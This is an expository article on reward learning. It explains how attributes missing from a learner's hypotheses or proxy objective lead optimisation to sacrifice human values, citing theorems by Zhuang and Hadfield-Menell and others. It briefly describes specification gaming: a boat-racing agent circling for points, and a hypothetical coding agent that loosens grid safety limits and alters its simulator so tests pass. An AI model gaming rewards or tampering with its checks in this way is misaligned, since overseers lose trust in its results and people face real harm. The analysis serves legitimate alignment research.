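# Attributes left out of a reward learner's hypotheses, and what happens to the human values they stand for

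## Reward hypotheses and what it means to leave an attribute out

Reward learning is a family of artificial intelligence methods in which a machine observes people's behaviour to infer what they want. The name comes from the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every situation and action, with higher numbers for better ones. An algorithm then searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Engineers can write the rule by hand, but it is hard to get right. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system got a high score by spinning in circles around the targets and never finished the race.

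Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that a machine should start out uncertain about what people want and treat their choices, commands, requests and even their inaction as evidence. It begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each reward function that might be right, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. Inverse reinforcement learning is a technique of this kind. It infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour observed. Inference is necessary because, as Steinhardt and Evans stress, nobody observes human values directly.

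Russell cites a result showing that a robot of this design has non-negative value to the people it serves. The result depends on assumptions about the prior, including one about its support, the set of reward functions that start with a probability above zero. Problems arise when people's actual reward function is outside that set.

### A robot arm carrying a cup

Here, an attribute is an aspect of the world that people value, such as a dry laptop or the safety of a bystander. To represent an attribute, the machine computes a quantity called a feature from the states it passes through. A feature may not match its attribute exactly. For example, distance from a laptop is a decent but imperfect stand-in for keeping the laptop dry.

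Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, work with a household example. A robot arm moves cups from a shelf down to a kitchen table, and a person shows it how by taking hold of the arm and guiding it. The robot can compute three features of any path:

- efficiency, the sum of the squared velocities along the path;
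- distance between the cup and the table, added up over the whole motion;
- intrusion on the laptop, which is zero while the cup stays outside a sphere around the laptop and grows the deeper the cup goes inside.

The person cares about one more thing. She wants the cup kept away from her body, and no feature measures that.

Bobu and colleagues write the robot's objective as a cost, which is a reward with the sign flipped:

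cost of a path = θ₁ × efficiency + θ₂ × table distance + θ₃ × laptop intrusion

The features stay fixed and the robot learns only the weights, θ₁ to θ₃. Each set of three weights is one hypothesis about what the person wants. For instance, the weights (0, 1, 0) describe someone who wants the cup close to the table and cares about nothing else. Together, the hypotheses make up the reward hypothesis space, which is the set of all reward functions that the learner can represent and to which its prior gives nonzero probability.

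To learn from a demonstration, the robot also needs a model of how people choose. If it assumed that people always take the best path, one clumsy movement would rule out the truth. Bobu and colleagues therefore use a noisily rational model, in which people tend to pick better options but sometimes slip:

probability of choosing a path is proportional to exp(−β × cost of the path)

The parameter β measures how reliably a person chooses well. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the chance of error approaches zero. If one path has a reward one unit higher than another, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to take it as the other at β = 1, and about 20 times as likely at β = 3. Doubling every weight has the same effect on the predictions as doubling β, so Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights and let only their proportions vary.

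A small calculation shows how the learner updates its beliefs. Suppose it gives equal prior probability to two hypotheses, that the person cares only about the table or that she cares only about the laptop. She can take a low path, which passes close to both objects, or a high path, which stays far from both. If she cares about the table, the low path has a reward of −1 and the high path a reward of −3. If she cares about the laptop, these rewards are swapped. At β = 1, she would take the low path 88 per cent of the time if she cares about the table and 12 per cent of the time if she cares about the laptop. When the learner sees her take the low path, its probability that she cares about the table therefore rises from 50 to 88 per cent.

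### Three errors that look alike

The robot may have the wrong weights. It may put too much weight on efficiency and too little on the laptop, and so swing the cup over the keyboard. This is misweighting, where an attribute is in the objective but has the wrong importance relative to the others. Misweighting can do damage, but evidence can repair it because the right weights are already in the hypothesis space and each correction moves probability towards them. In one example, Bobu and colleagues recorded a real person guiding the arm so that the cup stayed near the table. The person's movement was imperfect, but the inference still found the right weights, though with less certainty than after a flawless simulated demonstration.

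A different error occurs when a designer writes the objective down and leaves out something the robot can represent. Suppose she tests the arm in a kitchen with no laptop and writes an objective based only on efficiency and table distance. That objective becomes the proxy objective, the function the system optimizes in place of what people want, and it gives laptops no weight. But the robot still has a laptop feature and hypotheses that give it weight. Inverse reward design, a method that Bobu and colleagues describe among earlier work, uses these hypotheses by treating the written objective as evidence about what the designer wanted in the settings she had in mind. An objective written for a kitchen without a laptop is poor evidence about laptops, so a range of laptop weights stays plausible and the robot can take that range into account when it plans.

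The cup's distance from the person's body is a worse case because it is an omitted attribute, meaning that people value it but no reward function in the hypothesis space depends on it. There is therefore no weight to correct. Suppose two paths score the same on efficiency, table distance and laptop intrusion, but one passes well clear of her and the other passes just under her chin. Under every hypothesis the two paths have the same reward, so she is equally likely to choose either. If she then guides the arm along the clear path ten times in a row, those choices are equally probable under every hypothesis, and the robot's probabilities for the hypotheses do not change. When the robot later moves on its own, it has no reason to prefer the clear path.

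In practice, when she pulls the cup away from herself, she will usually change the other three features too, and the learner will then take the pull as evidence about those features.

A robot with a laptop weight of zero and a robot with no laptop feature move the arm in the same way, so people can tell them apart only when they try to correct them. Keeping probabilities over many hypotheses instead of one best guess does not make up for a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues point out that such methods work out which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. Their own method tries to close this gap by estimating how well the hypotheses explain what the person did.

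Hypothesis-space misspecification is the general name for cases where the true reward lies outside the hypothesis space. An omitted attribute is one cause. Another is a feature with the wrong shape. The laptop feature, for example, drops to zero at the edge of its sphere, but the owner may still worry beyond that point. Mistakes about how people choose are a separate problem. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café and finds it closed. A learner that assumes she knew the opening hours may conclude that she wanted a walk. The reward for a drink may well have been among its hypotheses, but its assumption about what she knew was wrong.

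### Why attributes go missing

A designer could add a fourth feature for the person's body. That would fix the problem in this kitchen, but it wouldn't settle how the cup should move around a sleeping cat or a guest who dislikes sudden motion, and the list of such cases has no obvious end. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) assume that people care about too many attributes for anyone to list them all for a robot.

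Even an attribute that everyone has thought of may be hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users, whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take effort and money, and community well-being is extremely difficult. The designers in the example settle for revenue and engagement quality, even though they know they value the other two.

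Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that economists and lawyers have dealt with this problem for decades under the name "incomplete contracting". The ideal contract between an employer and a worker would fix the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but nobody writes such contracts. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what both parties would want if a hurricane destroyed the crop or the peas arrived rotten.

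Rewards have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. People who draft contracts or design rewards fail to imagine every circumstance, and both tasks take thought and money. Some contract terms are useless because no court could verify them or because the parties cannot describe them unambiguously, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare these to rewards that no known learning technique can implement. Some gaps are deliberate. The parties may expect to renegotiate once they know more, or to let a third party settle disputes, much as designers may plan to revise a reward after watching the system run.

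These reasons do not all produce the same error. A designer who ran out of time may have left a term out of the written objective even though the robot can represent it. An attribute that nobody thought of, or that nobody can turn into a feature, is more likely to be missing from the whole hypothesis space. The comparison with contracts is weakest for strategic omissions, where a party hides what it knows to get better terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that this reason applies less obviously to reward design, since designers do not bargain with their machines over the reward.

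They conclude that reward misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for it. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, because a bonus for scores draws effort away from things tests don't measure, like creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this argument to self-driving cars. Speed is easier to reward than courtesy to other drivers, so a designer may have to weaken the reward for speed to keep the car courteous.

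Human contracts work tolerably well despite their gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier AI safety research to explain why. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later a vase stands in its way, and since the reward covers only boxes, the robot knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract covers only boxes walks around it. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract, so if she broke the vase she might have to pay for it, lose the job, or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need a similar appeal to norms outside the reward function. The robot would have to be able to consult these norms, since Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider programming them in as impossible as writing a complete contract. This is a research programme, and it faces the same difficulty as the kitchen example, because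 a norm about personal space can guide the arm only if the arm can represent how close the cup is to a person.

### Early statements of the worry

The starkest early version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), which draws on his many posts for the blog Overcoming Bias. It imagines a mind that has nearly all of human value and lacks only boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. This mind finds one highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind has the right feelings but lacks the idea that feelings should be about something real, so it enjoys the sense of discovery without discovering anything. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one dimension of value whose loss alone would make the future worthless, but he does not claim this of every dimension.

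These are thought experiments about an agent that controls the entire future and that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky says that the defence of the thesis is in his earlier posts and would take more than a day to summarize. The essay makes it plausible that a single omission could be ruinous, but it gives no way to tell which omissions would be. The agent he describes is also very different from a household robot that a person can correct by hand.

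*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a comment on Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) for the website Edge, considers a system that optimizes a function of many variables when its objective depends on only some of them. Russell writes that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. The cup's distance from the person is unconstrained in this sense, so the robot will move the cup under her chin if that path scores even slightly better on its objective.

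Others have disputed how often this happens. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that the remark is probably true of a system that maximizes something, because maximizing pushes it into unusual territory, but doubts that it is true of a system that only has to bring its variables to plausible values. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. The distinction between maximizing and reaching a plausible value seems right, and the robot arm is on the dangerous side of it because its planner minimizes a cost. The objection from uncertainty is less convincing for omitted attributes. An arm that is unsure of its surroundings has reason to avoid anything that might interfere with its objective, but that objective leaves out closeness to the person, so the uncertainty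 gives it no reason to keep clear of her. Russell's "often" doesn't specify when extreme values occur, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later worked out exact conditions for a simplified world.

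## Why optimizing an incomplete objective lowers the attributes left out

Russell's remark concerns variables in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the case where everything people value draws on the same limited resources. A system that maximizes only some of these things then gains by lowering the others, because each reduction frees resources for the ones it maximizes.

### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute people value. Human utility, U, is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. The feasible states are those where a constraint function, C, is at most zero. C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can physically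 take.

The human gives the robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes. Neth calls this a subset proxy in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes. The robot then moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy eventually gets as close as possible to its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if it has none. They assume nothing else about the path, so their results hold for any optimization algorithm that meets this condition.

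This robot receives no corrections and does not learn, so the model applies both to a designer who forgot a term and to a learner with no hypothesis that includes the attribute. The model also assumes the robot perfectly measures the attributes in its objective, so any harm comes only from leaving the others out.

### Omitted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 is that if the path converges to some state s*, every omitted attribute is at its floor in s*. The proof is short:

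1. Suppose an omitted attribute k is still above its floor at s*.
2. Lower k a little. The proxy keeps its value because it doesn't depend on k. C falls, because it is strictly increasing in k, so some of the budget is now free.
3. Spend the free budget on an included attribute j. Since C is continuous, there is some small increase in j that keeps the state feasible.
4. The proxy is strictly increasing in j, so the new state has a higher proxy value than s*.
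5. A path that converges must end at the highest feasible proxy value. So s* was not the end of the path, which contradicts the assumption.

This argument does not depend on human utility. The robot would trade away k for any gain in j, however small, even if people valued k a million times more than j. For the same reason, the theorem does not show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since an attribute that people barely care about may be best kept at its minimum.

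Their content-recommendation example, where the proxy includes revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and community well-being, shows how the harm can arise. Utility is the sum of the four attributes. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100, which stands for users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Suppose every floor is zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. One path it might take is this:

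| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy (revenue + quality) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises utility, because revenue and quality start out scarce. Moving resources towards them brings utility to 20, the highest value possible in this world. After that, every gain in the proxy lowers utility. The trade-off is worst in the last stretch, where the proxy rises by only 0.14 while utility falls by 1.86.

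The final loss is modest because diversity and well-being can't go below zero, which keeps the final utility at 14.1 or above. Whether there is a loss at all depends on the starting point and on how much the proxy omits. A system that began at (2, 2, 2, 2), with a utility of 8, would end up well ahead. If the proxy also included diversity, the original system would finish with about 5.77 of each included attribute and no well-being, for a utility of 17.3, compared with the 16 it started with.

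Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this example meets the conditions of their second theorem, under which losses can grow without limit, but this seems to be a mistake. The constraint is a sum of squares, which rises again as an attribute drops below zero, so it is strictly increasing only for non-negative values. Even if well-being could fall to −1,000, pushing it there would gain the system nothing, and (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) would still be the best state for the proxy. Losses can grow without limit only if lowering an attribute always frees more resources.

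### Losses without a limit

Take two attributes, x and y, whose total may not exceed zero. Utility is (1 − exp(−x)) + (1 − exp(−y)), and the proxy is x alone. Each attribute contributes less and less as it grows and can never add more than 1, but there is no limit to how much it can subtract. Suppose the robot raises x and pays for it with y:

| x, y | Utility |
|---|---|
| −1, 1 | −1.09 |
| 0, 0 | 0 |
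| 1, −1 | −1.09 |
| 3, −3 | −18.1 |
| 10, −10 | about −22,000 |

The first step again raises people's utility, but here the decline stops only when y reaches its floor. If the floor is −3, utility ends at −18.1, and if there is no floor, it keeps falling forever.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which this happens whichever attributes the designer includes. For any utility level u, however low, consider the set of states that available resources allow and whose utility is at least u. If this set is compact for every u, then for every incomplete proxy and every attribute k that it omits, a low enough floor for k ensures that optimization lowers utility to u or below. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call such optimization u-costly. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this result.

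In a space like this one, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded. The set here is always closed because U and C are continuous, so it is compact if it is bounded. Roughly, this means that the world can't keep changing in one direction without eventually going over budget or having a utility below u. In the example, if u = −10, neither attribute can subtract more than 11 from the utility, because the other can't add more than 1. Neither attribute can therefore be below about −2.5, and the budget then prevents either from rising above about 2.5. All the states within the budget that have a utility of at least −10 therefore fit inside a small square.

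The proof that compactness leads to ruin resembles the proof of Theorem 1:

1. Fix a level u and look only at the affordable states with utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, the proxy has a highest value somewhere in it.
2. At that state, lower the omitted attribute k slightly and spend the freed budget on an included attribute. This requires the floor of k to be low enough to allow the move.
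3. The proxy is now higher than at any state with utility of at least u. The new state must therefore have a utility below u.
4. The robot keeps going until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. Along the way it passes the best value available among the acceptable states, and from then on utility is below u.

If the robot's proxy value fluctuates instead of steadily approaching its highest value, utility may recover at times, but it repeatedly falls to u or below. In the example with u = −10, any floor for y below about −2.5 is low enough for this to happen.

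For the other direction, suppose that for some u, the set of states with utility at least u is unbounded. If an attribute can rise forever while utility stays at or above u, a designer can use that attribute alone as the proxy. If an attribute can fall forever while utility stays at or above u, the designer can leave it out and reward the others. In each case, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a path that raises the proxy as far as possible but keeps returning to states with utility at least u.

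Compactness is hard to picture, so they also give a simpler test, which uses what they call sensitivity. The sensitivity of an attribute is the utility gained from it per unit of shared resource spent on it, at the current state:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of each attribute is 1 ÷ (2sᵢ). At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 and well-being about 0.07, so a unit of resource does seven times as much good when it goes to revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities equal 0.1, and moving resources around no longer helps. At (7, 7, 1, 1), revenue has a sensitivity of about 0.07 and well-being 0.5. The robot still moves resources towards revenue because its proxy contains no information about the sensitivity of well-being.

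By Proposition 1, the sets are compact if three conditions hold. First, each attribute's sensitivity must never increase as the attribute grows, and must tend to zero. Second, U and C must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Third, raising any attribute by one unit must always use at least some fixed amount of the resource.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose the world moves in a straight line forever. Some attribute must fall, because otherwise even the minimum resources required would eventually exhaust the budget. In time, each unit of resource moved to the rising attributes adds almost no utility, while each unit taken from the falling ones removes at least as much as it would have at the start. Past some point, every unit the robot moves therefore loses at least a fixed amount of utility, and the losses add up without limit. The exponential example meets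 all three conditions. The recommendation example fails the last one, because near zero an extra bit of an attribute takes almost no resources.

Falling sensitivity is a reasonable assumption about much of what people value. An extra hour of sleep matters more to someone who has had two hours than to someone who has had eight. The theorem also requires that utility can fall without limit, which is more doubtful.

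### Trades that cost nothing

The result fails when the resource is worth the same whichever attribute it goes to. Let utility be x + y and let the budget again require x + y to be at most zero. A robot that maximizes x can move the world from (0, 0) to (1,000, −1,000), and utility is zero in both states. Theorem 1 still applies, since y drops as far as it can, but utility does not fall. The acceptable states for u = −1 form an infinite diagonal strip, which is not compact.

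Neth gives a case where maximizing an incomplete proxy also maximizes utility. The total of x and y may not exceed 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Every unit moved from x to y raises utility by one, so the result holds wherever the floors are. But if the proxy is x, each unit moved from y to x lowers utility by one, and without a floor the loss has no limit. A world where compactness fails can therefore still be unsafe. Some incomplete proxies are harmless there, but a designer who doesn't know about the missing attribute can't tell whether hers is one of them.

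*When Goodharting is optimal* makes a related argument about uncertain agents. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the example, a robot can move one square left or right on each turn, and it is unsure which of two reward functions is correct. Each function rewards it for every turn it spends in a particular square. If the reward per turn stays constant, the robot does best on average by staying in the square that is more likely to be rewarded and ignoring the other. This is "perfectly optimal" given what the robot knows, even though it looks like reckless pursuit of one goal. The essay attributes people's unease about such results to information they implicitly have but could not put into the reward functions. For the attributes in this model, the missing information would often be that returns diminish.

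### High floors

Theorem 2 shows that optimization would be ruinous if floors were low enough, but not what happens with the floors real attributes have. Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Both have floors of zero, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and utility is x + y. Optimizing a proxy that includes only happiness leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. For someone who started at (3, 3), utility falls by nearly a third, from 6 to 4.25, but for someone who started at (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases.

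Neth also objects that the condition excludes any utility function that is bounded below. Every feasible state has at least the minimum utility, and the set of feasible states is unbounded. But a proxy can still do harm when utility has a lower bound. For example, passing utility through an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so the robot still abandons beauty and the outcome is still worse than the best available, even though the compactness condition no longer holds.

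Neth therefore suggests two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. With Theorem 1, it implies that the robot won't finish in a best feasible state. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. With Theorem 1, it implies that optimization eventually leaves people worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

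These conditions are closer to what people fear, because they concern actual floors and an actual starting point. But harm can occur without Actual Balance. In the recommendation example, the start at (1, 1, 7, 7) does not satisfy it, because a world without well-being but with plenty of the other three attributes would have a utility of 17.3, higher than the starting utility of 16. The robot still drives utility down to 14.1, because it sacrifices diversity and well-being together. It would be enough for the starting state to be better than every feasible state in which all the omitted attributes are at their floors. Either version is hard to apply in advance, because it requires judging how much worse the world would be without an attribute that perhaps nobody has thought of.

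### Attributes that rise together

Omitted attributes may also improve along with the proxy. Even in the recommendation example, a system that starts at (1, 1, 1, 1) has slack in its budget and can raise all four attributes together until it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5). In data collected during that stretch, the proxy and utility would be perfectly correlated. The correlation breaks down once the budget is used up, because the system can then raise revenue and quality only by lowering the other two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out more generally that a correlation under ordinary conditions does not establish that maximizing the proxy maximizes the target. It also cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful, since that depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

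Sometimes an omitted attribute has a lasting physical link to the objective. Suppose a warehouse system maximizes the number of parcels packed and omits the health of the staff, but sick people pack slowly. Suppose also that output can be at most one unit above health, and neither can exceed 10. Maximizing output then brings it to 10 and keeps health at 9 or more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this case because it assumes that lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others, whereas here lowering health below 9 would reduce output.

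Health is protected only up to the level at which it stops affecting output, so the last unit can still be traded away. If the warehouse replaced its packers with machines, their health would no longer affect output at all, and this protection would disappear. Similarly, a path that keeps the robot arm's cup low over the table will often keep it away from the person's face too, until she leans down to pick something up.

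### Stopping early

Both theorems describe where optimization ends, and Neth points out that they imply nothing about the short run without further assumptions about the path. On the path in the table above, a system that stopped anywhere before (7, 7, 1, 1) would leave people better off than at the start. A system might never reach that point if it has little power to optimize, or if its proxy stops rewarding revenue above some target. The theorems don't apply to a proxy with such a cap because it isn't strictly increasing.

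But the model doesn't guarantee an early period of improvement. Its assumptions allow the robot to take a wasteful route from (1, 1, 7, 7) straight towards (1.1, 1.1, 0, 0), which raises the proxy by 0.2 and cuts utility from 16 to 2.2. When there is an early improvement, designers who test the system during that period see the proxy and people's satisfaction rise together, and may wrongly conclude that more optimization will bring more of both. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under strong assumptions, freezing the omitted attributes or revising the proxy along the way can prevent the loss.

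### Catastrophe without a list of attributes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a similar warning under different conditions in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their model has no attributes and no shared budget. An agent chooses a policy, the environment produces an outcome, and a true reward function assigns that outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent knows the environment and maximizes a proxy reward function. This proxy may depend on everything people value, but the designer has conveyed only a limited number of bits about the true reward.

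Rewards are bounded, which limits how large losses can get, so Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to two baselines. The first is the best result a policy can achieve when it is chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. Their example is a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there without doing anything useful or harmful. The second is the average result when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to the true one, which may lead it to rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume that the second result is much worse than the first, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

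In one of their examples, a utility company uses a coding agent to run the software for an energy grid. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that made random changes would probably do little damage, because it would struggle to get any of them accepted.

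Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits required ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D

p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. D is a relative entropy, which measures how far apart two probabilities are, in this case the safety threshold and a figure close to the average result of optimizing an unrelated reward. D grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1 ÷ p arises because any one good outcome may be out of reach, so the proxy must also rank the alternatives correctly, and it takes roughly 1 ÷ p of them to find one that is attainable.

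Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives, which would make a safe proxy impossible to specify in practice. The requirement depends heavily on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a comparison figure of 0.01 and p equal to one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits. A designer who could write that down directly would need 290 megabytes, but a person comparing two outcomes supplies at most one bit per comparison. For D alone to require terabytes, the comparison figure would have to be around 2 to the power of minus sixteen trillion. That amounts to assuming that almost no arrangement of the world is worth anything, which the theorem does not prove.

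The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so nothing can be learned about one outcome's reward from another's. Nearly the opposite is true in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's world, where more of any attribute is always better. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group. They argue that knowing the groups need not help, since the outcomes in a group may all be attainable or unattainable together. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a group as broad as "the grid keeps running safely" contains a huge number of outcomes, and a capable agent could almost always reach one of them. If a reward model can generalize across groups that broad, the factor 1 ÷ p shrinks to nearly one.

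The two papers therefore support different conclusions about whether a proxy has to omit an attribute to fail. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a proxy fails only if it omits an attribute that competes with the included ones and can fall a long way. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, a proxy can fail without omitting anything, but only if good outcomes are extremely rare and knowledge about one gives little information about the rest.

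In both models, limited optimization can still help. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, about an agent that gains from a higher proxy reward but is penalized for straying from the uninformed baseline policies. No matter how few bits the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and optimization strength yields better results than the baseline, provided that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem gives no procedure for finding that combination.

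## Whether leaving an attribute out is worse than giving it the wrong weight

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can't show whether leaving an attribute out is more dangerous than giving it the wrong weight. Every proxy in the model leaves out at least one attribute, so there is no proxy with all the attributes but wrong weights to compare against.

The claim that human value is fragile, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, covers both omitting a value and giving it the wrong weight. Yudkowsky's examples remove something outright, such as boredom or contact with reality, and Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the remark that these are rather specific ways of being slightly different. But Yudkowsky has also written that if someone began to mutate an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value an AI created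 by following it would fall off rapidly. The usual argument for this is that a slightly wrong utility function tracks the true one in familiar conditions but stops tracking it when a powerful optimizer searches far beyond them. Carlsmith points out that this argument sets no limit on how small the difference may be, and that people's values also differ from each other. If a wrong weight does as much harm as an omission, two people who care about the same things in different proportions have reason to fear a future optimized for the other's values. He does not think the argument is airtight, and says that its defenders need to explain when and why the two functions diverge. For objectives built from attributes, this can be worked out in simple cases.

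### The case from logarithmic utility

Suppose an agent divides a fixed budget between several attributes. Let fᵢ be the share of the budget that goes to attribute i, and let wᵢ be how much people care about it, with the weights adding up to 1. Utility is

w₁ log f₁ + w₂ log f₂ + … 

The logarithm has diminishing returns, since doubling a share adds the same amount of utility whether the share was large or small. As a share approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit.

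The agent has the right formula but uses weights vᵢ, which also add up to 1, in place of the true ones. The loss follows in four steps:

1. By the agent's reckoning, a little more budget for attribute i adds vᵢ ÷ fᵢ per unit.
2. At the division the agent likes best, this gain is the same for every attribute, because otherwise it could do better by moving budget from a low gain to a high one. The shares are therefore proportional to the weights, and since both add up to 1, fᵢ = vᵢ.
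3. By the same reasoning, the best division for people is fᵢ = wᵢ.
4. The loss is the utility of the best division minus the utility of the agent's division, which is the sum of wᵢ log wᵢ − wᵢ log vᵢ over all attributes.

This can also be written as

loss = w₁ log(w₁ ÷ v₁) + w₂ log(w₂ ÷ v₂) + …

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true weights from the assumed ones. Information theorists use it to measure how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. It is zero if the two sets agree and positive otherwise.

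The loss also has an everyday reading. Multiplying the whole budget by some factor adds the logarithm of that factor to utility, so any loss is equivalent to losing part of the budget and dividing the rest perfectly. With true weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, different errors cost the following:

| Error | Assumed weights | Loss | Equivalent cut in budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two weights swapped | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.10 | 10% |
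| Third weight cut tenfold | 0.61, 0.37, 0.02 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Third weight cut a thousandfold | 0.625, 0.375, 0.0002 | 1.20 | 70% |
| Third attribute omitted | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | infinite | 100% |

Small errors in the weights lead to little loss, even if every weight has one. If the logarithm of each weight has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the expected loss, as a fraction of the budget, is at most σ² ÷ 2. Errors of around 10 per cent in every weight therefore lose at most about half a per cent of the budget. The loss is small because moving a little budget from one attribute to another hardly changes utility near the best division.

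In this world, leaving an attribute out is clearly worse than giving it the wrong weight. People can tolerate an agent that gives an attribute a thousandth of its proper weight, because the agent still spends a little of the budget there, and the first bit of spending is worth the most.

### What the infinite loss depends on

The loss is infinite because an omitted attribute gets nothing and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Suppose every attribute has a floor of 1 per cent of the budget, perhaps because some of it survives without any spending. Omitting the third attribute then produces a loss of 0.43, equivalent to losing 35 per cent of the budget. An agent that includes all three attributes but makes the third ten times too important relative to the others gives it 71 per cent of the budget. The loss is then 0.57, equivalent to losing 43 per cent. Overvaluing an attribute can therefore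 do more harm than omitting it, because it leaves too little of the budget for the others.

Changing the utility function can also reverse which error is worse. If each attribute contributes its weight times the square root of its share, returns still diminish and the first bit of an attribute still has an extremely high rate of return, but having none of it lowers utility by only a finite amount. With the same true weights, omitting the third attribute now loses 5 per cent of the best achievable utility, while swapping the weights of the first two loses 11 per cent.

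The argument that omission is worse therefore holds only if utility falls very far as an attribute approaches its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem similarly requires floors low enough for utility to fall below any given level. Such a large fall is plausible for food or breathable air, but less so for the diversity of recommended content, which people could do without even if they missed it.

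### Proxies that include every attribute

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine a training process that guarantees that the agent values every attribute people value, but not that it makes the same trade-offs. They call the resulting objective a tradeoff proxy if it is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. For attributes a and b, for example, people's utility might be 2a + b while the agent maximizes a + 2b.

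Their theorem uses the Pareto frontier, which is the set of feasible states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Take any level of utility, η, below the best achievable. A proxy is η-catastrophic if expected utility ends up at η or below as the agent's optimizing power grows without limit, whatever the starting point and whichever method of optimization it uses. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less to people. (If the feasible set lacks its own edge, they count the edge as part of it.)

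One direction of the proof follows from the fact that a tradeoff proxy can reach its highest value only on the frontier. At any other state, some feasible alternative has at least as much of every attribute and more of one, and the proxy gives that alternative a higher value. So if maximizing the proxy always brings utility to η or below, the frontier state where the proxy peaks must have utility of at most η.

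For the other direction, Cross and colleagues take an arbitrary frontier state and build a tradeoff proxy that peaks there and nowhere else:

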